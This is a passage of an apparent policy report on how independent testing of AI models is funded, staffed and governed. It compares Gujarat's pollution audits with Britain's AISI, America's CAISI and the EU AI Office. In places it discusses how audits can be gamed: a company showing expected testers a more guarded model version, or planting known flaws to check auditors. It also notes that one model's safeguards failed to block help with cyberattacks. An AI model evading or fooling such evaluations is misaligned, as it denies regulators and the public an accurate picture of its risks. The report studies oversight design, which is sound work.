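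Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce these conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national audit rules of 2025 adopt part of the design. They require auditors to be assigned to projects at random and bar them from auditing projects to which they have financial, professional or family links, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But the rules leave payment to later government guidelines, Mongabay India reports. If those guidelines let plants pay their auditors directly, a plant could still influence an auditor by delaying a payment or adding to it, even though random assignment would stop auditors from winning repeat business by being lenient.

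The experiment lasted only two years, so the colleges had little time to form relationships with the auditors they were rechecking. A permanent scheme would also have to guard against such relationships.

### Twice as many inspections

An agency could instead send its own inspectors more often. The same four economists tested this in Gujarat at the same time, partly at the same plants. They doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

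Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections did little because they went to the wrong plants. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose, and extreme violators had the most to fear from the board. When officials decided where to go, they visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times.

An invented example shows how much targeting can matter. Suppose 10 plants out of 100 are gross violators. Ten random visits will find one of them on average. An inspector who uses local knowledge to choose the ten plants, and is right only three times in ten, will find three.

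The experiment added visits and took away the officials' choice of where to make them. To separate the effects of these two changes, Duflo and colleagues mathematically modeled how the board chooses plants and how plants respond, and used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In their simulations, inspections that officials targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure is less certain than the experimental result because it depends on the model being roughly right.

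The result supports Gailmard and Patty's view that discretion lets an agency use what its officials know. It also suggests that making European data protection authorities handle every complaint has a hidden drawback. But officials who can choose whom to visit can also avoid visiting their friends. A sensible compromise would be to let inspectors choose most of their visits and assign the rest at random. If inspectors on the random visits kept finding serious violators whom they had never chosen to visit, the agency would know that its targeting was poor or corrupt.

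Even the board's targeting was far from ideal. Duflo and colleagues found that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could supply some of that information, so the board might gain more by reforming the audits to guide its existing inspectors than by hiring new ones.

### Higher pay in Mexico

An agency also needs people who can do this work. Higher pay might attract more capable candidates, but some economists worry that it would also attract people who care less about public service.

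Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, set out this worry in a simple model. Leaving aside later changes of plan, a person will take a public job if

w + π ≥ v,

where w is the pay, π is the value the person places on serving the public, and v is what they could earn elsewhere. Someone who could earn 4,500 pesos a month elsewhere will accept 3,750 only if public service is worth at least 750 pesos to them. At 5,000 pesos, they will accept even if it is worth nothing to them. If ability and public spirit are unrelated in the population, higher pay therefore lowers the average public spirit of applicants. If abler people also tend to be more public-spirited, higher pay can raise both.

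In 2011 the Mexican government wanted to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. The agents would find out which public services were lacking and help fix the problem. A lottery determined the pay announced at each of 106 recruitment sites, with 65 offering 5,000 pesos a month (then about $500) and the other 41 offering 3,750. A total of 2,254 people took a three-hour exam covering their reasoning, personality and attitude to public service.

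Higher pay attracted more capable applicants. Those at the high-pay sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs than those at the low-pay sites, who had averaged about 3,480. They also scored half a point higher on a 12-question reasoning test and were more likely to have work experience. They were no better educated, perhaps because the government had advertised at community colleges and nearly everyone who applied was well educated.

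Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that higher pay put off public-spirited people. Applicants at the high-pay sites scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about motivation for public service. They were about as likely as other applicants to say they had volunteered in the past year, but about ten percentage points less likely to report charity work. Job applicants have a reason to sound public-spirited in self-reported answers like these, though that reason applied at both kinds of site.

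The government then used a second lottery to choose which eligible applicants got an offer. Of those selected at the lower salary, 43% took the job, and the higher salary raised this by 15 percentage points. Few people in either group refused. Most of the difference came from candidates whom recruiters could no longer reach three or four weeks after the exam. Some had presumably found other work. Faster hiring might have kept some of them without higher salaries, though the experiment did not test this.

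Higher pay also made remote posts easier to fill. Of the candidates recruiters reached, about 80% accepted a job within 100 kilometres of home at either salary. When the job was more than 200 kilometres away, only 25% accepted at the lower salary, but about 80% accepted at the higher one.

A 33% rise in pay increased applications by 26% and the share of selected candidates who took the job by 35%. Multiplying the two effects gives about 70% more recruits, or roughly 2% more for each 1% of extra pay. The increase in applications was not statistically significant, so the combined estimate is uncertain.

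These results are encouraging for an agency that can afford to compete on pay. The two Mexican salaries were around the 65th and 80th percentiles of local wages, so the increase lifted the job's pay above that of many alternatives. A one-third raise would still leave patent examiners earning well below the best-paid staff at law firms, and the gap for AI specialists may be much wider. The experiment also did not measure how well the recruits worked after they were hired, whether they stayed or whether they kept learning.

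### Could audits of AI models work this way?

Rechecking was possible in Gujarat because pollution has a true value, which a second team could measure at the same chimney with the same equipment. If the team got a very different number, the auditor had probably lied or been careless. A recheck would reveal less about an AI audit. An auditor who reports that a model can't help someone build a weapon may be honest but wrong, because nobody thought of the right way to ask. If a second team then gets dangerous help from the model, it may just be more skilled. Paying auditors for accuracy would also be difficult, because in practice it might mean paying them to agree with the recheckers, which would encourage everyone to run the same familiar tests.

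A 2012 theoretical paper by Rahman, which Duflo and colleagues mention, may offer a partial way around this. It proposes that whoever employs a monitor should secretly change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could have a known flaw built into a copy of a model and give the copy to an auditor. The regulator would then have a right answer to check the auditor's report against. This would catch lazy auditors, but finding a planted flaw is weak evidence that an auditor would find one that nobody planted.

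Other parts of an AI audit are much closer to measuring smoke. A second team can confirm whether a company ran the safety tests it described, whether the safeguards it tested are the ones its customers get, and who can copy the model's files, so it would make sense to start rechecking there. The recheckers would need standing access, because a company that has to approve each visit will know when one is coming. Gujarat's plants knew the dates of their ordinary audits and could run their pollution filters on those days. An AI company could likewise show expected visitors a more carefully guarded version of its model.

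Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors. The Gujarat study used 42 audit firms in its first year, and more firms wanted to join than it could use. Few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and some of these organisations already work for the companies that make the models. After excluding those with a conflict of interest, a regulator might have only one or two left to choose from. Auditors also need time to learn how a company's systems work. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year, but that gives the auditor and the company more time to grow close.

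Payment is the easiest part to copy. A government could charge AI companies a fee and pay the auditors from a common fund, even if there were only three auditors. This would avoid the conflict of interest in the Boeing case. An auditor who hoped to sell other services to a company it audited would still have a reason to please that company, so the fund would work best alongside a ban on such sales.

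Gujarat's plants also cut their pollution because their operators expected the pollution board to act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, the board had ordered utilities cut off at about a tenth of the plants. The AI Office can fine a company that ignores a bad audit, but most AI institutes cannot, so more honest reports to them might change very little.

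## The British and American AI institutes

### Two offices that depend on goodwill

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, test frontier models, the most capable of their time. Much of this work is pre-deployment evaluation, which means checking for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before a model's release. Unlike Gujarat's pollution board, the institutes cannot penalise the companies they deal with. They also cannot make a company hand over a model or postpone a launch.

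The British and American institutes both date from November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit. The British AI Safety Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, grew out of a taskforce that the government had given £100 million in start-up funding. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate more on national security and foreign models. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about it uses the older abbreviation.

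AISI gets models because companies choose to share them, and CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that the government had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and related research. Later that month the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website describing the three new agreements and gave no reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The deletion makes it harder for outsiders to check what the companies promised, or whether the companies have any say over what CAISI publishes.

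### How much money CAISI has

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $100 million a year because they measure different things. Most come from IFP, a think tank that wants the center to have more money, and from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

| Yearly amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before |
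| About $15 million | That appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026 |
| $20 million | The amount a House bill would authorise |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the center |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal year 2027: an $11 million base and $16 million for expansion |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for doing everything the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan asks of it |
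| About $100 million | What the bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks it will need |

CAISI has received only the money in the first two rows. A bill that authorises $20 million only permits Congress to provide that much later. The loan came from a federal technology fund and covered fiscal years that ended on 30 September 2026. In November, the Associated Press still put CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so CAISI may have less to spend now than in the summer.

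IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. With overheads, each employee would cost about $350,000, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing. Senior researchers would need higher salaries than that scale allows, and IFP points to special federal pay rules that permit them.

IFP says its $84 million estimate is similar to what peer organisations spend, but this adds little support because IFP checked its staffing assumptions against those same organisations, including AISI. The estimate also covers everything in the 2025 plan, and a presidential order has since given some similar work to other agencies.

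AISI has much more money than CAISI. The Associated Press put AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, and Transformer put it at almost six times. The ratios differ because the Associated Press used a CAISI budget of $10 million and Transformer used $15 million, but both imply a British budget of $80–90 million. Transformer also reported that AISI has more than three times as many staff. IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend about $850 million a year on AI testing to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget.

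### How AISI hired its experts

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has drawn some of the best technical people into government while paying less than the private sector. They link this success to the Civil Service Commission's support for urgent and specialist recruitment. The Commission oversees the rule that British civil servants are hired on merit through fair and open competition, and it can allow exceptions.

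Exceptions to competitive hiring let an agency hire a known expert before a company does. They could have helped several of Europe's data protection authorities, which had to recruit through general competitions that attracted mostly generalists. But managers who can skip a competition may hire people they know. In a field as small as AI testing, many of those people work at AI companies, so quick hiring could encourage cultural capture.

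Former AI company researchers hold senior jobs at both institutes. Jade Leung, who helped set up AISI and became its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind to lead AISI's research. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend. Transformer reports that CAISI, though small, is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

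Pay can't be the main attraction. Gailmard and Patty's model suggests that influence might be, and Leung's career is consistent with that. While at AISI, she was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she could use her understanding of the tests to explain them to the person making the decisions. But CAISI has hired well with far less influence. Perhaps the chance to examine unreleased models is attractive in itself, or recruits expected more influence than they got.

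Keeping people is a separate problem. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Short stays bring in current knowledge, which matters in a field that changes every few months. But staff on short stays are usually thinking about their next employer, and the patent data suggest that favours are most likely then. AISI lost some experience in September, when Leung gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

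AISI's staff have put some of their expertise into Inspect, a free, open-source tool for testing AI models, so that expertise will remain after they leave. A test written in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to a model (which may let the model use tools such as a web browser) and a method of scoring the answers. Another team can run the same test on a different model, or repeat it to check the first result. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States.

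Sharing its Inspect tool gives AISI a reputation among supporters other than AI companies, the kind of reputation Carpenter thought protects an agency. It also keeps AISI useful when companies withhold their models. Inspect makes it easier to ask a model questions, but someone still has to think of the right ones.

### What the tests have found

AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Some appear in the documents that companies publish with new models. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had identified and none that CAISI had.

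This is good evidence that AISI's testers are skilled and that companies let them test thoroughly. It is weaker evidence about CAISI, since the companies decide what goes into these documents and CAISI may have reported problems privately. It is also little evidence of whether either institute would stand up to a company, because a company benefits from hearing about a flaw it can fix before launch. A harder case would be a flaw the company could not fix quickly, where an honest report might delay the release. There is no public example of AISI or CAISI stopping a release.

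CAISI's weakness is clearest in the American government's decision to restrict foreign access to Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, formally made the decision, but Transformer describes the real process as a struggle among people with access to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The results apparently had little effect on the decision, and better testing would not have changed that.

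### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. The White House had him removed four days later. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, Rozen reported for Reuters. Arvind Raman, who had been running NIST for less than seven weeks, took over as acting director. The department promised a new director in the coming weeks (Quartz, 2026), but in November Raman was still doing both jobs.

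Meanwhile, other agencies were taking over some of CAISI's work. On 2 June President Trump signed an order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to selected partners; an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

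Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework by its deadline in early August. Companies can decline to take part, and outsiders can't examine the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant skills is in a position to catch a mistake.

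Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that officials asked CAISI's staff in the autumn to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this, and the evidence is thinner than for the changes of director. It is also unclear whether staff only have to keep the White House informed or need its approval.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

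The best-known sign of trouble at CAISI is that it partly stopped publishing its findings. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new order. They expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing results inside government.

A report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, appeared on 17 July, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) summarises its findings. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model of its type when it came out in June. Its overall abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model from the previous December, and its hacking abilities to those of an Anthropic model from February. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of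 American models. However, it seemed better than other Chinese models at resisting attempts to hijack it.

CAISI's full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long, more than a token summary. The White House had not yet finished its framework, so the pause had probably not expired. More likely, officials made an exception for a Chinese model.

The report also left out findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI no longer published such findings, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The center's page under its new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still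 features the GLM-5.2 assessment as news.

The pause seems to have ended public reports on American models, and one kind of finding about Chinese models had also disappeared. The loss of reports on American models may be smaller than it sounds, because although the American institute published joint reports with AISI on Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2024, its best-known recent reports were about the Chinese company DeepSeek. Still, an office that is allowed to publish only on foreign models gives a misleading picture, because readers learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models but have to rely on American companies to describe their own.

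One reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a detailed report on how a model helped testers break into a computer might teach criminals to do the same. In a letter, Republican senator Ted Budd accepted that the NSA had an important role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI could withhold the dangerous details and still say which safeguards had failed.

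According to Carpenter's theory, an agency with varied supporters can resist political attack. CAISI had defenders in both parties, and OpenAI called for strengthening it only a week before the pause. The GLM-5.2 report appeared three weeks after Budd's letter, though there is no evidence that he caused this. The other restrictions continued. CAISI's reputation may be too new to protect it, or its supporters may not care enough to punish the White House for ignoring them.

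### Britain's 17 days

AISI's difficulty in 2026 came from the American government; no British minister stopped it from publishing. On 24 September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, and gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, and that Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

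On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, but they are counting the days between the two newspaper reports, and AISI began losing access before the first one. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The reversal only gave companies permission to share their models, so they can still refuse.

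AISI had more money, more staff and a better publishing record than CAISI, but none of that helped, because its access depended on companies that had more to fear from Washington than from London. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had already described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models. A British law compelling access would only partly solve this. It would give an American company a legal reason to resist an informal request from Washington, but a company facing contradictory orders would probably obey the government that can block its exports.

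An evaluation before release is useful mainly because there is still time to fix any problems found. If American agencies use the full 30 days that the June order allows and the company launches soon afterwards, AISI might get the model only a few days before the public does, which would make formal access much less useful.

### Who wanted these changes?

By Carpenter and Moss's test, the American events of 2026 are much better evidence of political control than of capture.

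The removal of Burns is most clearly a case of political control. The White House removed him because it disliked Anthropic, the AI company he came from, though such a background might ordinarily raise worries about industry capture. Anthropic's rivals may have benefited, but there is no evidence that they asked for his removal. The episode is still bad for recruitment. If an official can be removed in four days for having worked at a company that is out of favour, fewer experts will apply, and those who do may be chosen partly for their political connections.

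The pause in publishing is harder to classify. Companies gain when the government keeps quiet about flaws in their models, but the known orders came from security officials. OpenAI was also publicly asking for a stronger CAISI, though this is weak evidence of what it wanted in private, because a company can safely support a tester that has no power over it and may prefer one to a regulator.

Industry may also have worked through politicians. In Transformer's account of the Mythos and Fable decision, business leaders advised the president and an economic official pressed for terms that suited the industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists susceptibility to outside interests among the reasons to distrust the administration's oversight of AI. These are grounds for suspicion about decisions on releasing models, but they do not connect any company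 to the order that stopped CAISI's reports.

The September request to withhold models was an unusual form of political control, because the government that weakened AISI does not run it. The companies complied, but Anthropic had been submitting models to AISI and publishing the findings, so there is little reason to think it wanted an excuse to stop.

The institutes' ordinary dealings with the companies may be a greater source of capture than any of these events. A company that dislikes a report can decline to share its next model, and the testers know this without being threatened. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, future access is a reward for discretion. The reward goes to the whole institute, so even an official who never wants an industry job has a reason to be tactful. The public record contains no example of either institute softening a finding for this reason, but so many of the findings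 are private that an example would be hard to find.

CAISI's official duties add to the risk. According to NIST's page, the center is industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research, and it is also supposed to help guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It is awkward to test a company's product while representing its interests overseas. Bernstein thought commissions came to look after an industry as they aged, but CAISI was formally given that job in its first few years.

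### Proposed remedies and their drawbacks

Congress has never written CAISI's duties into law, so an administration could abolish CAISI or give its work to another body. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish CAISI by statute and authorise $20 million a year. Supporters think this would protect CAISI and help it recruit.

The bill would probably make CAISI harder to close, but it would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. The center survived and kept testing models, but it lost its directors, its freedom to publish and its influence. After Trump v. Slaughter, Congress can do little to protect a director from dismissal, so a right to publish on a fixed timetable would be more useful than a guarantee that the center will exist. A detailed law could also go out of date, as the 1912 Radio Act did when broadcasting began.

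Obernolte wanted to raise the bill's figure to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the center would need. Transformer reports that a rule limiting spending in such bills prevented the increase. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase, so party disagreement was apparently not the obstacle.

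CAISI needs money to run tests and hire people. But Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, expects that $20 million would let it do its present work only "a little bit better". The money also would not make anyone listen to the results. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency that finds more has more that others would like it to hide.

The source of the money matters too. IFP suggests that the administration could move funds to CAISI from NIST's main research account of about $1.1 billion. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 6% of that account. The administration could move the money quickly, but it could also take it back quickly. IFP also supports a NIST foundation through which companies and charities could fund joint projects and fellowships. If AI companies paid for fellowships at the office that tests their models, the arrangement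 would start to resemble Gujarat's, where factories paid their own auditors.

The House bill calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either by making it a separate agency within the Commerce Department or by placing it in another Commerce office. The department exists mainly to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning people about a profitable product. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy has supercomputing agreements with AI companies and experience with dangerous technologies.

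If CAISI moved, it would lose its connection with NIST, which has a long reputation for careful measurement and close links to the people who write technical standards. A national security department would also be more likely to classify CAISI's results. And since the White House gave the orders in April and June, moving CAISI elsewhere in the executive branch would offer little protection from similar orders.

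**Licensed private auditors.** The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private organisations to audit frontier models. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft lost most Democratic support because it also restricted state laws on AI, but its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

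This could add testers faster than the government can hire them. But the Gujarat experiment suggests that licensing will not keep auditors honest if the companies they audit choose and pay them. CAISI would also need enough skilled staff to spot a bad audit. An office that can pay fewer than 30 specialists could become as overstretched as the FAA unit that oversaw 1,500 people at Boeing.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a British version, in which AISI would help set requirements for private testing firms and the national accreditation service would certify them. They cite a government estimate that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They admit that AISI would need a wider mandate and warn against overstretching its technical staff. AISI may also hesitate to say that many of the tests are poor if ministers expect it to help the testing industry grow.

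The Federation of American Scientists' article suggests using research centers that the federal government already funds, such as those at MIT and Carnegie Mellon, to check the NSA's classified assessments. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. The article acknowledges that another layer of review would take time and resources. This review would reduce the risk of capture much more than the risk of political control, because government departments fund the centers.

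The Associated Press reports that some people see CAISI's new link with the White House as an opportunity, because it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, since officials took little notice of CAISI's work on Mythos. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

Britain has some evidence that closeness can work. On 29 November, AISI's directors warned Burnham that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called this highly uncertain (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times (2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).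 Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published all of it. He then proposed four principles for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, including checks by independent experts who might work inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

Few technical offices get a hearing like that. But the letter did little to test AISI's independence, because neither the prime minister nor the leading AI companies minded its warning. Burnham had announced in September that AI would be at the top of his G20 agenda, so a warning about AI was useful to him. He also said that his proposals drew on conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene.

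Companies may be less welcoming once independent checks produce results they dislike. At the same hearing, the MP Liam Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Experts working inside a company would see more than AISI does now, but they would work alongside its staff every day and might need its permission to publish.

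Working closely with ministers also brings an agency close to their other aims. When Leung stepped back, the AI minister praised her both for building AISI and for establishing "AI Growth Zones" across Britain. She had been leading tests of AI's dangers while helping the government expand the industry. There is no sign that this affected AISI's findings, but a future adviser might have to choose between publishing a damaging result and protecting an investment that the prime minister wants.

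## The European AI Office

The European AI Office can order companies to do what AISI and CAISI can only ask them to do, but it has few specialists to use that power. Its AI safety team has fewer than 40 people. AISI had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

### What the Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had these powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models:

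- Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand a company's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including the source code. It can use this power when a company's information is insufficient, or to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm such as a cyberattack or loss of control over the model.
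- Under Article 93, it can require a company to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose these fines for withholding information or access as well as for breaking the Act's other rules.

The Commission must let a company answer the preliminary findings before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

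Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to everything the company's own employees can see, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It can also make the company switch off any logs of what the testers do, a sensible precaution because a company that could watch the tests might learn to prepare for them. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings.

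The Office had good reason to want these powers. In the months before August, it and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once the powers began, IAPP reported.

### How many people do this work

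Published counts of the AI safety team differ slightly. The Next Web put it at 36 people in late July, while a Commission official told Soares that it had 38. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the team had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. People joining and leaving could easily explain these differences.

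The larger figure of 145 covers all six of the Office's teams, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. The safety team and the regulation and compliance team together have 72 people, which is probably the fairest count of how many could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. These people have other work too, because the Office enforces rules on labelling and banned uses for some AI products.

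Reports about new posts also conflict. On 30 July Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed the posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. A day later McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the EU was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Soares's account is more specific and probably right.

Even with the extra posts, the two teams would have about 110 people. In its report, Pour Demain called for at least 160 by 2030, and a member of the European Parliament writing in European Business Review wanted more than 200 within about a year. Both figures were based on estimates of a workload that did not exist yet, but the Office is well short of either.

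### Why the Office struggles to hire

Transformer found several obstacles to hiring technical staff in 2025. The Office was advertising salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn millions. The EU's rigid pay scales made it hard to offer more. Staff have to be EU citizens, and political pressure to balance 27 nationalities narrows the choice further. Many Europeans with the right skills have moved to the United States or prefer to live in cities such as London and Paris. Outside specialists often join the Commission as contract agents, who can usually stay only six years, so they have less reason to learn skills that are useful only inside it.

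Hiring also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruiters in the Mexican experiment lost touch with candidates over a much shorter wait. Faster hiring would probably cost less than matching company salaries, and it would not require changing the pay scales.

AISI competes for the same people. It can pay more than ordinary civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025, although the Office had also recruited Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI.

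The important post of lead scientific adviser took a long time to fill. In 2024, Petropoulos and Reddel warned in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the Office would find it hard to attract scientists without a well-qualified adviser. Applications closed that December, but the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

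More money would not remove all these obstacles. If Parliament and the EU's governments approve the new posts but recruitment doesn't change, the AI Office, like Italy's data protection authority, could end up with posts it cannot fill.

### Borrowed experts

The Office makes up for some of its shortage with a scientific panel of 60 experts, who advise it on how to test models and which ones pose systemic risks. The panel can send the Office a formal alert that may lead to an evaluation, and it can ask the Commission to demand information from a company. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities, according to the European Commission. Thirteen come from countries outside the EU, including Canada, China and the United States, so the Office gets advice from people it could not employ.

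Article 68 of the Act requires panel members to be independent of AI providers and to declare their interests. But it is hard to find people who understand frontier models and have never dealt with the companies that make them. One member, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. Another, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for AI companies. Researchers who need early access to models have a reason to stay on good terms with these companies, while those who have built careers on studying AI's dangers may be inclined to find them. A panel this large and varied is less likely than a single adviser to lean one way.

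The Commission can also hire outside evaluators to test a model. It chooses them itself, which avoids the worst feature of Gujarat's old audit system. When it judges an evaluator's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The company whose model is being tested can object but must give reasons. The regulation doesn't limit which companies evaluators may work for afterwards, although the patent data suggest that hopes of a future job are a bigger risk than past ties. Lawfare also describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the Office's own staff.

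The Office also receives information from people who were not hired to provide it. It has a confidential tool for employees who want to report violations, a form for public complaints about certain AI products, and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. Employees may know the most, but they risk their careers by reporting. Companies that use another company's model may notice problems with it, but they depend on the model's maker and may also compete with it. If a complaint from one of these companies leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing the case. This gives businesses a small part of what Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for public-interest groups.

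### A code written with the companies

Most of what the Office knows about a model comes from the company that made it. The code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out what companies can do and document to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, Soares reports.

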